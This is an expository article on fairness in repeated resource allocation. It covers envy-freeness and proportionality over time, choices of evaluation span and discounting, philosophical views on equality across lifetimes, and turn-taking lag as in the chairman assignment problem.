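# Fairness over time in repeated resource allocation: judging turn-taking by the whole history

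## How repeated allocation differs from dividing things once

Repeated resource allocation is the problem of repeatedly deciding which members of a fixed group get something they cannot all have at once. For example, laboratories share a telescope, roommates divide the same chores every week, and vehicles take turns on a single-lane bridge. The theory comes from fair division, a field on the border of economics, mathematics and computer science that goes back to work by Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster in the 1940s. Most of that field concerns a single decision about how to divide a given set of goods among a given group of people. Repetition changes the problem because later decisions can make up for one that looks unfair on its own.

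In the smallest case, two agents (people, organisations or programs that can receive the resource), A and B, both want one indivisible item. Whoever doesn't get it envies the other, and the only way to avoid this is to give the item to nobody. If the item is allocated twice, A can have it in the first round and B in the second. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (Igarashi, Lackner and colleagues, 2023) uses this case to show that a sequence can be free of envy even though neither of its rounds is.

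### The static definitions

Fair division has a few standard criteria, all first developed to judge a single allocation. The setting has n agents and a set M of items, and agent i assigns a value vᵢ(g) ≥ 0 to each item g. Values are *additive* when a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, so that vᵢ(S) = Σ vᵢ(g) over the items g in S. This excludes items such as a left and a right shoe, which are worth little apart. An allocation X gives each agent i a bundle Xᵢ, with every item in exactly one bundle.

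Suppose A and B must split two slots on a shared machine. A values the morning at 6 and the evening at 4, while B values the morning at 3 and the evening at 7.

An allocation is *envy-free* if no agent values another's bundle above its own:

vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Xⱼ) for every pair of agents i and j.

If A gets the morning and B gets the evening, neither envies the other. A values the morning at 6 and the evening at 4, and B values the evening at 7 and the morning at 3.

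*Proportionality* drops the comparison with other agents and looks only at each agent's share of the whole:

vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for every agent i.

Both agents value the two slots together at 10, so each agent's proportional share is 5, and the same split gives them 6 and 7. Under additive values an envy-free allocation is always proportional, which follows from adding up each agent's envy-freeness inequalities over all agents. The reverse can fail, as Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, but only with at least three agents. With two, the other agent holds everything else, so an agent with at least half the value has at least as much as the other. With three, an agent might value its own bundle at 4 and the other two at 6 and 2, so it has a third of the total of 12 but envies the agent whose bundle it values at 6.

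Since a single item already defeats both criteria, researchers mostly work with relaxed versions. *Envy-freeness up to one item*, or EF1, holds if for every pair i and j where Xⱼ is not empty

vᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Xⱼ ∖ {g}) for some item g in Xⱼ.

An allocation is EF1 if any agent's envy of another would disappear if one item were removed from the other's bundle. If A takes the single item that both want, the allocation is EF1, because without that item A has nothing for B to envy. This example shows how weak the criterion can be, and Amanatidis and colleagues note that the removed item may be a house.

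*Proportionality up to one item*, PROP1, makes the corresponding allowance for shares. For every agent i who does not already hold everything,

vᵢ(Xᵢ ∪ {g}) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for some item g outside Xᵢ.

PROP1 is weaker still. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024) note in *Temporal Fair Division* that EF1 implies PROP1, but PROP1 does not imply EF1. Suppose there are two identical items, each worth 1 to both agents, and A takes both. B has 0 and its fair share is 1. Hypothetically giving B one more item would bring it up to 1, so the allocation is PROP1. It is not EF1, because taking one item away from A still leaves A with 1 and B with 0. The example matters more under repetition, because the two items can be one item allocated in two successive rounds, and PROP1 then holds even though B has never won anything.

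The last criterion concerns waste. An allocation X is *Pareto-optimal* if there is no other allocation Y with

vᵢ(Yᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Xᵢ) for every agent i, and vⱼ(Yⱼ) > vⱼ(Xⱼ) for at least one agent j.

If A gets the evening and B the morning, their values are 4 and 3. Trading slots would raise these to 6 and 7, so the original allocation is not Pareto-optimal. Giving A both slots is Pareto-optimal, because any change would leave A worse off, but B gets nothing. Pareto-optimality is therefore not enough by itself to show that an allocation is fair.

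These formulas are for goods. When an item is a burden, Igarashi and colleagues let EF1 hypothetically remove an item from either bundle, so an agent can also disregard one of its own chores. Their PROP1 likewise lets an agent hypothetically drop one item or add one.

For a single division, the relaxed criteria are easy to meet, but the exact ones are not. Letting agents pick in turn always produces an EF1 allocation of goods. Deciding whether an envy-free allocation exists is NP-complete, according to Amanatidis and colleagues, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

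### What later rounds change

Igarashi and colleagues distinguish two ways a fairness criterion can hold for a sequence of allocations. It holds *per round* if each allocation satisfies it, and *overall* if the bundles that agents have accumulated by the end satisfy it. If every round is envy-free, the total is too, because the per-round inequalities sum to the overall one. The converse fails because later rounds can make up for earlier ones, as in the swap at the start of this section.

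EF1 does not carry over from single rounds to the whole sequence in the same way. A round with a single contested item is always EF1, whoever wins it, so A could win a hundred such rounds in a row and leave B with nothing. Checking that each round is EF1 therefore shows very little about whether the whole sequence is fair.

A rule that tries to be fair in each round can still give a less fair result over many rounds than one that considers the past. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives an example in which Alice values a cake at 0.2 and a donut at 0.5, while Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose that one cake and one donut are available every round, that each agent gets one item, and that the rule makes the worse-off agent of that round as well off as possible. Alice then gets the donut every time, because the worse-off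 agent would get only 0.2 if Bob had it, rather than 0.3. After ten rounds she has 5 and he has 3. An allocator who considered past rounds could give the donut to Alice in six rounds and to Bob in the other four, and both would finish with 3.8. Over the ten rounds together, the round-by-round rule therefore leaves the worse-off agent with 3 when 3.8 was possible.

An allocation can also be efficient in every round but inefficient over the whole sequence. Igarashi and colleagues give an example with two items and four rounds. The first item is worth 4 to agent A and 3 to agent B, and the second is worth 5 to A and 9 to B. If A takes both items in two rounds and B takes both in the other two, A ends with 18 and B with 24. No single round can be improved without hurting someone, because any change takes an item from the agent who holds both. But both agents do better over the four rounds if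 A takes the first item every time and the second item once, for a total of 21, and B takes the second item in the other three rounds, for 27.

So far only totals have mattered, because under additivity the order of the terms does not change the sum. If fairness depends only on an agent's accumulated bundle, a win in the first round counts the same as a win in the last, and a win after a long wait counts the same as a win straight after another. People who live through the sequence may not agree. Goldberg, Robinson and Teh (2026), in *Minimizing Cumulative Envy in Allocating a Sequence of Items*, give the example of affordable housing that a city completes in phases. The authority knows when each unit will be ready and can make the final count even, but a group that waits years for its units may suffer disadvantages that the later units do not repair, and may lose trust in the process. Teaching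 duties and on-call shifts raise the same worry about burdens. Cookson and colleagues add that the allocator may know enough about the future to be confident that everything will balance in the end, but this may not be enough to reassure the agents. One response is to require fairness at every prefix, meaning after each round for everything allocated so far.

An allocator usually cannot change earlier rounds, so it has to compensate agents in later ones. Telescope time used last night, for example, cannot be reassigned. *Achieving a Fairer Future by Changing the Past* (2019) studies an exception, in which items can be moved after they are allocated. A university can move a microscope from one department to another, for instance, although this does not undo the first department's months of use. The paper counts how many moves it takes to keep the accumulated allocation EF1 in every round.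 With two agents, an allocator who knows the values of all future items needs no moves. Without that knowledge, the allocator needs at least one move for every six rounds in the worst case, and one per round is always enough.

That result also shows how much depends on knowing what comes next. *Online Fair Division* (Aleksandrov and Walsh, 2019) surveys problems in which past decisions cannot be changed and the future is uncertain. Suppose A and B both want today's item, and A gets it. If the same item arrives tomorrow, the allocator can give it to B. If tomorrow's item is of no use to B, there may be no way to make up for the loss, and the allocator could not have known this when it chose. Cookson and colleagues observe that, in practice, allocators usually have partial knowledge of the future. A food bank, for example, usually has some idea of next week's donations but cannot predict them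 exactly.

Agents also behave differently when past rounds affect later ones. In a one-off division without money, an agent who wants the item has no reason to admit that somebody else needs it more. When more rounds follow, a claim today can reduce what the agent receives later. *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money* describes a rule that gets agents to report honestly by promising favourable future allocations and threatening unfavourable ones. *Competitive repeated allocation without payments* builds on artificial payments. Repetition also makes the allocator's job harder, because agents can plan their claims around a rule that compensates losers.

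### Three settings that share a vocabulary

Papers on fairness over time study at least three different problems, often under the same name.

In the simplest form of repeated allocation, the same item comes up each round and one agent gets it. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents who compete for a single resource that they all value equally, with no planner to assign turns. Under those assumptions, counting an agent's wins also measures the value it has received. Lin, Fikioris and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, also study a single item, but each agent's value for it can change from round to round and is known only to that agent. For example, a laboratory may badly need a shared telescope this week and hardly need it the next. Two laboratories can then receive the same number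 of nights but get very different value from them.

In other settings, *the same set of items* returns each round. University courses need teachers every year, and laboratories need the same group of facilities every week. *Repeatedly Matching Items to Agents Fairly and Efficiently* (2022) starts from the observation that a fair allocation may become unfair when it is repeated. With several items, the allocator can also let agents specialise, as in the four-round example above, where A always took the item that B cared about less. Igarashi and colleagues explain that, for overall criteria, k rounds with the same items can be treated as one large division with k copies of each. This does not work for per-round criteria, because the single division does not specify which round each copy belongs to.

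The third problem has *new items arriving over time*, each possibly unlike any before it. A ground-floor apartment comes free, then a larger one across town. Someone who misses out on one item may never be offered a comparable one, so taking turns no longer guarantees equal value. It also matters a great deal what the allocator knows about later items. Choi, Li and Teh (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna*, distinguish "temporal" from "online" requirements. In a temporal problem, the allocation must be fair along the way, but the allocator may know the entire sequence in advance. An online rule must allocate each item without using any information about later ones. Choi and colleagues construct some rules that meet both requirements. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2026), in *Two Fish with One Net*, make the same distinction and use "repeated" only when the same goods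 return at every step.

Terms vary in meaning across the literature. Papadopoulos and colleagues use "temporal fair division" for a contest over one recurring resource. Cookson and colleagues use it for a possibly different set of goods each day, all known in advance, and Manurangsi and Suksompong use it for goods that arrive one at a time in a known order. A reader who applies a theorem from one of these papers to the setting of another should check what arrives, what the allocator knows and when the fairness test applies.

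When values are fixed and known, a single recurring item is a special case of a recurring set of items, which is itself a special case of a sequence of arrivals. Cookson and colleagues treat "identical days" as a restriction of their general model. A guarantee for any known sequence of arrivals therefore also holds in the two simpler cases, and an impossibility result for a single recurring item also applies to the two more general ones. Neither inference automatically extends to the model of Lin and colleagues, where values are private and change over time.

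### Three histories of eight rounds

A *history* is the full ordered record of who received what in each round. When one item comes up each time and exactly one agent wins it, the history is just a string of letters. Here are three, each eight rounds long:

- ABABABAB
- ABBAABBA
- AAAABBBB

In the sequence ABABABAB, agents A and B alternate strictly. In ABBAABBA, each agent wins one round in every pair, but the order flips from one pair to the next, which produces back-to-back wins. Papadopoulos and colleagues work through both sequences as a test case. In AAAABBBB, A wins every round in the first half and B wins every round in the second.

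In all three histories, A and B win four rounds each. If every win is worth 1 to both agents, each agent values its own share and the other's at 4, out of a total of 8. Judged on those totals, each history is envy-free and proportional, and therefore EF1 and PROP1. Each is also Pareto-optimal, because every round has a winner and one agent can gain a win only if the other loses one. These results are the same for all 70 possible orders of four wins for A and four for B, because they depend only on the final totals.

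Whether the order matters depends on what the resource is for. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention a bridge controller that is fair on average but lets one vehicle monopolise the crossing for long stretches, so the others wait unacceptably long. A laboratory whose observations take four nights in a row might prefer AAAABBBB to strict alternation, which would violate the assumption that every win is worth the same whenever it comes.

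## Choosing the span of time over which fairness is judged

In the history AAAABBBB, A wins the first four rounds and B wins the next four, so they are level only after the eighth. Anyone who calls this history fair or unfair has to decide when to judge it and how many past rounds to count. Researchers have used at least five different spans.

An allocator can judge fairness in *each round* separately, only in the *final total*, or over *every prefix*, meaning the rounds from the first up to each point in the history. It can also use a *sliding window*, which checks every run of a fixed number of consecutive rounds. Or it can let the *past fade* by counting all past rounds but giving older ones less weight.

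With two agents and one item that both value equally, an allocation is EF1 exactly when their win counts differ by at most one. For the three eight-round histories, that test gives these results:

| Span | ABABABAB | ABBAABBA | AAAABBBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each round | passes | passes | passes |
| Final total | passes | passes | passes |
| Every prefix | passes | passes | fails after rounds 2 to 6 |
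| Every window of two rounds | passes | fails in 3 of 7 windows | fails in 6 of 7 windows |

Whether a sequence is judged fair can depend on the length of the window. ABBAABBA fails with windows of two rounds because it contains AA and BB, but each agent wins twice in every window of four rounds. Some measures of turn-taking are averages over windows of this kind.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) puts several of these options into one framework. A status function gives each agent a number at any point in the history, such as its wins so far. A filter selects when to check fairness, and an aggregation function combines the statuses at those moments into a single score. Checking only at the end is *long-term* fairness, checking every p steps is *periodic* fairness, and checking at every step is *anytime* fairness. In *bounded* fairness, an event such as the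 delivery of another million vaccine doses triggers the check.

When fairness is checked more than once, the results can be combined by averaging them or by taking the worst moment as the score for the whole history. Both methods leave out who was behind, because they use a single fairness number for each moment. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also define an agent's unfairness at each moment as its status minus the average status, and add this up over time. For ABABABAB the sum is 2 for A and −2 for B, because A always wins first and B is never ahead. For ABBAABBA it is 0 for both, and for AAAABBBB it is 8 for A and −8 for B. ABBAABBA therefore does better than strict alternation on this measure, whereas strict alternation does better when fairness is judged over windows of two rounds.

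### Which results carry over from one span to another

With additive values, a history that is envy-free in every round is also envy-free in total, and Igarashi and colleagues show that the same is true of proportionality. The per-round inequalities add up over any set of rounds, so such a history is also envy-free over every prefix and every window, and it stays envy-free if older rounds count for less. The reverse is not true, since agents who take turns receiving a single item can end with equal totals even though the loser of each round envies the winner.

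Fairness at every prefix implies fairness overall, since the last prefix is the whole history, but it does not imply fairness in each round. Suppose B gets the only item on Monday, and A gets both of two identical items on Tuesday. After Tuesday the count is 2 to 1, which is EF1, but Tuesday's allocation alone is 2 to 0, which is not. Cookson and colleagues therefore look for allocations that are fair both on each day and over all days so far. Fairness at every prefix also does not imply fairness in every window of a given length, or the reverse. The sequence ABBAABBA is fair at every prefix but unfair in some windows of two rounds. AABBAABB is even in every window of four rounds but unfair after round 2.

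Pareto-optimality carries over in the opposite direction, from the whole sequence to each round, because improving one round would also improve the total. Rounds that are each Pareto-optimal can still form a sequence that is not, as in the earlier four-round example, where A and B ended with 18 and 24 although 21 and 27 were possible.

A simple trade illustrates the difference. Suppose A values the first item at 4 and the second at 5, while B values them at 3 and 9. A gives B the second item once and gets the first item twice in return. A loses 5 and gains 8, while B loses 6 and gains 9, so each is better off by 3. Because the trade involves items from three rounds, nobody could find it by looking at one round at a time.

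### The case for and against checking every prefix

Alamdari and colleagues argue for interim checks with a vaccine example. Two countries will each receive 40,000 doses over four months. Under one plan, country A gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then country B gets the same. Under the other, each country gets 10,000 doses every month. The totals are equal, but later doses cannot undo illness that earlier doses could have prevented. COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries as an input.

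Country B also has to trust that the promised deliveries will arrive. If supplies run out after two months, the first plan leaves B with nothing, while the second leaves the two countries equal. Fairness at every prefix protects agents if the sequence ends early, which matters most when nobody knows how long it will last.

The main argument against requiring fairness throughout the period is cost, since the plan with large consecutive shipments is the economical one in the vaccine example. Timing can also affect how much each agent gets out of the resource. Suppose laboratories A and B share an instrument for four weeks, with one laboratory using it each week. A values each of the first two weeks at 3 and each of the last two at 1, and B has the opposite values. The sequence AABB gives each laboratory a total value of 6. After week 2, however, B has had nothing and values A's two weeks at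 2, so B would still envy A even if one of those weeks were taken away.

To satisfy EF1 at every prefix, the laboratories have to split the first two weeks. If they also split the last two, each ends with 4, and no schedule that satisfies EF1 at every prefix gives both of them 6. The conflict is general. Cookson and colleagues cite a proof by Elkind and colleagues that, even with two agents, some sequences of items allow no allocation that is both EF1 and Pareto-optimal at every prefix.

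Checking less often gives the planner more freedom but lets an agent stay behind for longer. A monthly check on the two laboratories, for example, would allow the order AABB. A sensible interval therefore depends on how much being behind harms an agent and whether later rounds can make up for it.

### Whole lives or parts of lives

Philosophers have debated a similar question about equality between people. The usual view is that equality concerns complete lives. Thomas Nagel, quoted in Galanis and Veneziani's *Equality of when?* (2017), wrote that the subject of equality is "the prospective quality of their lives as a whole, from birth to death". If a city gives free transport to everyone over 65, a 20-year-old pays while a pensioner does not, but the 20-year-old will benefit later.

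In a doctoral thesis on justice between age groups, Bidadanure traces the appeal of this view mostly to two ideas. People usually think of someone as the same person in youth and in old age. They also think that a person may accept a burden now for a benefit later, although it would be wrong to impose the burden on one person for another's benefit. Bidadanure finds a better justification for the view in responsibility and compensation, since what people are owed now depends on what they had and what they chose before.

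McKerlie (1989), in *Equality and time*, challenged the complete-lives view for permitting even the most severe inequality at a given time, provided that the people involved later change places. In an example from Larry Temkin, quoted in Kappel's *Equality, Priority, and Time* (1997), a man called Job1 is healthy, rich and loved, while another, Job2, is a sick and penniless beggar. After forty years their situations reverse, so their lives are equally good overall. Many readers feel that something was wrong during those forty years, and that the reversal does not remove it.

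One alternative is to compare how well off people are at the same time, which McKerlie calls the *simultaneous segments* view. Another is to compare *corresponding segments* of their lives, such as one person's childhood with another's. Bidadanure illustrates the difference between complete lives and simultaneous segments with Temkin's diagram of two people, whom she names Anna and Bob. Each lives for about eighty years, but Anna is born twenty years earlier. Both have a lifetime total of 20 points of well-being, but Anna is one point ahead in each of the three periods when both are alive.

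Judging lives in segments has its own problem, which is that it can treat inequality that reverses the same as inequality that lasts a lifetime. Galanis and Veneziani compare two societies in which lives have four stages. In the first, half the people have well-being of (10, 10, 0, 0) and the other half have (0, 0, 10, 10). In the second, half have 10 at every stage and half have 0 at every stage. The gap is 10 at each stage in both societies, so a measure that adds up the gaps scores them the same, although half the people in the second have zero well-being all their lives. Temkin concludes that none of the views is satisfactory in every case.

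The simultaneous view also depends on details that seem morally irrelevant. If everyone's well-being rises with age in the same way, moving one person's birth by a few months creates an inequality between contemporaries. The result can also depend on whether we divide lives into ten-year or twenty-year periods. Since the view ignores inequality between people who never live at the same time, it can favour a policy that makes all contemporaries equal but leaves later generations with nothing.

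Galanis and Veneziani separate the task of measuring existing inequality from the task of describing the equal distribution a society should aim for. For the second task they defend corresponding segments, under which everyone has the same pattern of well-being over life and therefore the same total. One objection is that this allows a society where the young are always happy and the old always miserable. They reply that there may be good reasons to reject such a society, but inequality is not one of them, because the old were just as happy when they were young.

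Kappel argues that the examples instead support *priority*, the view that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. On this view, the problem in the Job case is that someone is living in misery, and the gap between the two men does not matter in itself. Kappel admits that one could keep equality between lives and add a separate concern for suffering, but he finds priority simpler. McKerlie (2001), in *Dimensions of Equality*, agrees that it is easier to defend applying priority to particular times than applying equality to them. Huemer (2003), in *Non-Egalitarianism*, rejects equality as a value altogether. One premise of his argument is that it makes no difference how evenly well-being is spread over a single life.

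The complete-lives view still has defenders. In *Complete Life Equality, Sufficiency And Efficiency*, Gosseries (2023) holds that lifetime equality should generally prevail when it conflicts with equality in a particular period. But he also holds that people should be able to meet their basic needs throughout their lives, even if ensuring this increases lifetime inequality.

The choice is simpler in repeated allocation when all agents enter in round 1 and stay to the end. Simultaneous and corresponding segments are then the same, leaving only the choice between judging the total and judging its parts. AAAABBBB is a small case of changing places. Judging each round alone, like adding up gaps between segments, cannot distinguish it from AAAAAAAA. Gosseries's position suggests a combined rule, with equal totals as the main aim and a limit on how badly any agent can do along the way. How strict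 that limit should be depends on the resource, since a laboratory that waits four nights for a telescope is not as badly off as Job2.

### How much of the past to count

Every span also needs a starting point. Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, use the example of two lecturers who share a teaching load. Over four semesters, one has taught 8.5 courses and the other 3.5. The department now has three more courses to assign. The paper scores the fairness of an assignment as

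F = 1 − (largest load − smallest load) / total load.

An even split of 1.5 courses each scores a perfect 1 if F covers only the new semester, but 1 − 5/15, or about 0.67, if F covers the whole history, because the gap of five courses remains. Giving all three courses to the lecturer who has taught less scores 0 for the semester but 1 − 2/15, or about 0.87, for the history. Maximizing F over the whole history each semester therefore means making that assignment now, giving the same lecturer 2.5 of the three courses next semester, and splitting the courses evenly after that.

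The span can also extend into the future. Suppose the department knows that the lecturer with the heavier past load cannot teach next semester. Giving that lecturer 0.5 courses now is then best, because it makes the totals exactly equal after two semesters. With no courses now, that lecturer's total would end up too low.

Torres and colleagues let the planner limit the history to the last T decisions. With T = 1, the gap of five courses shrinks to one, because last semester one lecturer taught two courses and the other taught one. They also define a version in which old loads fade by a factor γ each semester. If the department splits every new load evenly, the fading score reaches 0.99 after 2 semesters when γ is 0.25, after 5 when it is 0.5 and after 26 when it is 0.9. The score improves only because the measure gives old loads less weight each semester. The paper describes this improvement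 as faster compensation for past unfairness, but one lecturer has still taught five more courses than the other.

Kumar and Yeoh apply the same idea to what agents receive. Each agent i has a remembered total Zᵢ, which the allocator updates in every round t:

Zᵢᵗ = γ Zᵢᵗ⁻¹ + uᵢᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1.

Here uᵢᵗ is the value the agent receives in that round. A win from k rounds ago counts for γᵏ of its original value. All rounds count equally when γ = 1, and only the current round counts when γ = 0. For values in between, Kumar and Yeoh give two measures of how far back the history matters. The *half-life* is the number of rounds after which a win counts for half, and the *effective window* is the sum of all the weights, 1/(1 − γ).

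| γ | Half-life in rounds | Effective window in rounds | Weight inside that window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 5 | 67% |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 10 | 65% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 64% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 63% |

The latest m rounds carry a share 1 − γᵐ of the weight, which gives the last column. An effective window of ten rounds therefore still places about a third of the weight on earlier rounds, while a sliding window of ten rounds places none there.

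Discounting past wins can change who should get the next turn. Take the history AAABB, where each win is worth 1 before discounting and the next turn goes to the agent with the smaller remembered total. Without a discount, A has 3 and B has 2, so B is next. With γ = 0.9, A's wins are worth 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 2.20 and B's are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.90, so B is still next. With γ = 0.8, A's wins are worth 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 1.56 and B's are worth 1 + 0.8 = 1.80, so A is next. The order switches when γ is about 0.85.

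The choice of γ also has a lasting effect here. With γ = 0.9, B catches up in the next round and the two then alternate from equal totals. With γ = 0.8, they also alternate, but A wins first, so A's lead in actual wins moves between one and two forever and B never gets back the win it was owed.

Whether discounting old rounds is acceptable depends on the reason for doing it. Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research in which people give distant events less weight and forgive old wrongs more easily. This may help predict which allocations people will accept, but it does not show that an old claim has expired. Their example of a latecomer gives a different reason. Alice is alone for ten rounds and receives everything, and then Bob joins. An allocator with full memory gives Bob everything until he has caught up, even though Alice took nothing from him. With a discount, her early rounds gradually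 stop counting against her. Kappel discusses a related idea about lives, which compares people at each moment by their total well-being, giving less weight to well-being further from that moment.

### Memory as a practical limit

Kumar and Yeoh's other argument for discounting is computational. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. Standard methods assume the problem is *Markovian*, meaning the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Alamdari and colleagues point out that fairness usually breaks this assumption. A server with one doughnut and two waiting customers cannot tell who should get it without knowing who got the earlier doughnuts.

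The usual remedy is to add a record of the past to the state. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough only if the agents' statuses can take finitely many values and a machine with finitely many states can keep track of them. Running totals in an endless sequence do not meet this condition, although Alamdari and colleagues note that a real process may end before the limit matters.

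Kumar and Yeoh calculate how quickly the record grows. If an agent can receive at most u_max per round, its total after t + 1 rounds is between 0 and (t + 1)u_max. The number of distinguishable totals per agent grows in proportion to time, and the number of combinations for n agents is that number raised to the power n. With a discount factor γ, no remembered total can exceed u_max/(1 − γ), however long the process runs. For γ = 0.99 and wins worth 1, the limit is 100.

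Replacing totals with averages does not solve the problem, because updating an average requires the number of rounds it covers, which also grows without limit. As that number grows, each new round changes the average less. *DECAF* (2025), by the same two researchers, describes this effect for standard measures of inequality, which early decisions can change a lot and late ones very little. A separate difficulty arises at the start of the history, when nobody has received anything and everyone is therefore perfectly equal. A program can learn to keep it that way by giving nothing to anyone. *DECAF* starts the agents with small random totals to prevent this.

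Kumar and Yeoh tested the effect of memory in a simulation with ten agents and two items per round. Most agents' needs varied randomly between 0 and 1, but two advantaged agents always had needs between 0.8 and 1. The allocator trained for one million rounds, split into episodes of 100 to 10,000 rounds, and each configuration ran ten times. Without memory, inequality was high throughout. With full memory, the allocator did well in episodes of up to 500 rounds, but at 10,000 rounds it was no fairer than the one without memory. The versions with discounted memory learned to allocate fairly at every episode length.

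A discount factor of γ = 0.9 was enough when the program maximised the product of the agents' remembered totals, but it needed γ = 0.99 to raise the smallest total, because most decisions then had no immediate effect on the fairness score.

These results apply to allocators trained for a fixed number of rounds. One million rounds contain 10,000 episodes of the shortest length but only 100 of the longest, so the allocator with full memory got little training on the large totals that arise late in a long episode. A fixed rule, which gives each item to whoever has received the least, needs no training and can use full totals for as long as the process lasts.

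Some methods shorten the record without losing track of who is behind. One that Alamdari and colleagues include for comparison subtracts the smallest total from everyone's, and another resets all totals to zero whenever they are equal. If two agents strictly alternate, either method keeps the stored totals at 0 or 1, and old claims don't weaken with age. This works as long as the gaps between totals stay small, which isn't guaranteed while a program is still learning.

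## Recording the history and choosing a reference to compare it with

A string of letters such as ABBAABBA is a complete record only if every round has exactly one winner, everyone wants every turn, all turns are worth the same, and all agents have equal claims. Otherwise, the record should also list, for each round, who claimed the resource, who received it, whether there was a tie, what the round was worth, and what share each agent was entitled to.

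Suppose three colleagues take turns driving a shared car to work. Over six days A drives three times, B twice and C once. A and B ride every day, but C works from home every other day and rides only three times. On the days when all three ride, each owes a third of a drive, so C's fair total is one drive and C owes nothing more. On the other three days A and B each owe half a drive a day, which brings their fair totals to 2.5. Calculating these totals requires a record of who rode each day as well as who drove. With only a list of drivers, we might compare everyone with an equal split of two drives each and wrongly conclude that C owes one. *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling* (Liu and Reis, 2025) discusses this carpooling problem, in which the allocator can choose only agents who have a share in that round.

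The history also needs a row for each round that nobody wins. If two laboratories' requests clash and leave a telescope idle for a night, deleting that night from the record makes the telescope seem better used than it was and the waits seem shorter. The history should include agents' claims as well as their wins, because otherwise an agent that was absent looks the same as one that was excluded. Claims are weaker evidence than wins, though, since an agent can exaggerate its needs.

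### What counts as a win

In the Honey-Jar Game, several agents race for one prize. An agent that arrives alone gets the full reward. If some but not all of the agents arrive together, each gets a small fixed payment, and if they all arrive together, nobody gets anything. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, work through a history of six rounds with three agents. The agents who reach the prize are A, then B, then C, then A and B together, then C, then A. The results depend on what we count:

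| Count | A | B | C | Lowest ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole wins | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| All arrivals | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Reward, if a tie pays each agent a third | 2.33 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.57 |

If only sole wins count (the first row of the table), A and C are level and B is behind, so an allocator who gives the next turn to whoever has won least would choose B. If every arrival counts (the second row), B and C are level behind A, and the allocator would have to break the tie between them.

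Whether a tie should count as a win depends on whether the tied participants can both use the resource. Two people who reach a lift together can both ride in it, so both arrivals should count, but two cars that meet in the middle of a single-lane bridge block each other, so neither should. From here on, a *win* means a sole win unless a tie is mentioned.

Ratios of the lowest count to the highest can be badly misleading. If all the agents collide in every round, their arrival counts are equal and the ratio is 1, although nobody has received anything. Papadopoulos and colleagues also point out a problem with calculating these ratios only for agents that have won at least once. If A and B alternate and C never wins, C is left out and the ratio is again 1. Including C would make the ratio 0, but it would also be 0 if nine agents out of ten shared the prize evenly and the tenth got nothing. It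 is safer to record every agent's count, including the zeros.

### Lag behind a proportional share

Knowing what each agent received is not enough to judge a history, because we also need something to compare it with. The simplest reference is each agent's proportional share of the rounds so far. Let αᵢ be agent i's share of the resource, with all the shares adding up to 1, and let Wᵢ(t) be the number of rounds it has won out of the first t. Its *lag* after round t is

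lagᵢ(t) = t·αᵢ − Wᵢ(t).

An agent with a positive lag has won less than its share, and one with a negative lag has won more. When every round has one winner, the lags add up to zero. In the six-round history above, each agent's equal share is two wins, so A and C have a lag of 0 and B has a lag of 1. These lags add up to 1 because the tied round had no single winner.

Shares need not be equal. Suppose three laboratories paid for an instrument in the proportions 3:2:1, so that their shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The order AAABBC gives them the right totals after six rounds, but A is 1.5 wins ahead after the third. The order ABACBA keeps them much closer to their shares:

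| Round | Winner | Lag of A | Lag of B | Lag of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | B | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | A | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | C | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 5 | B | 0.50 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| 6 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No agent is ever more than 0.5 ahead or behind. No other order can improve on this, because whoever wins the first round is immediately at least 0.5 ahead.

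Mathematicians have studied how small an allocator can keep the lags in general. They call this the *chairman assignment problem*, after a union of states that takes its chair from one state each year and wants each state's number of chairs to stay in proportion to its weight. With n agents, the allocator can always keep every lag, after every round, between −L and L, where

L = 1 − 1/(2n − 2).

This limit is 0.5 for two agents and 0.75 for three, and it stays below 1 however many there are, so nobody has to be a full turn ahead or behind. No smaller limit works for all possible shares. *A Dynamical View of Tijdeman's Solution of the Chairman Assignment Problem* (Berthé, Carton and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the result. Robert Tijdeman proved in 1973 that a limit of 1 is always achievable, and Meijer found the exact value the same year, but neither proof showed how to construct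 the sequence. Tijdeman then gave a fast method for constructing it in *The Chairman assignment problem* (1980).

If shares can change between rounds, two rounds are enough to show that with three agents, the gap between each agent's wins and its accumulated shares cannot always be kept below 0.75. In this example, A, B and C have shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 in the first round, and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 in the second. If A or B wins the first round, it is 0.75 ahead. If C wins, A and B have each accumulated shares totalling 0.75 by the end of the second round. At most one of them can win that round, so at least one ends up 0.75 behind.

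In each round of Tijdeman's method, the allocator first rules out any agent that would be more than L ahead if it won. For each remaining agent, it then works out how many rounds the agent could go without winning before its lag reached L, which is (L − lagᵢ)/αᵢ. It gives the turn to the agent with the fewest rounds left.

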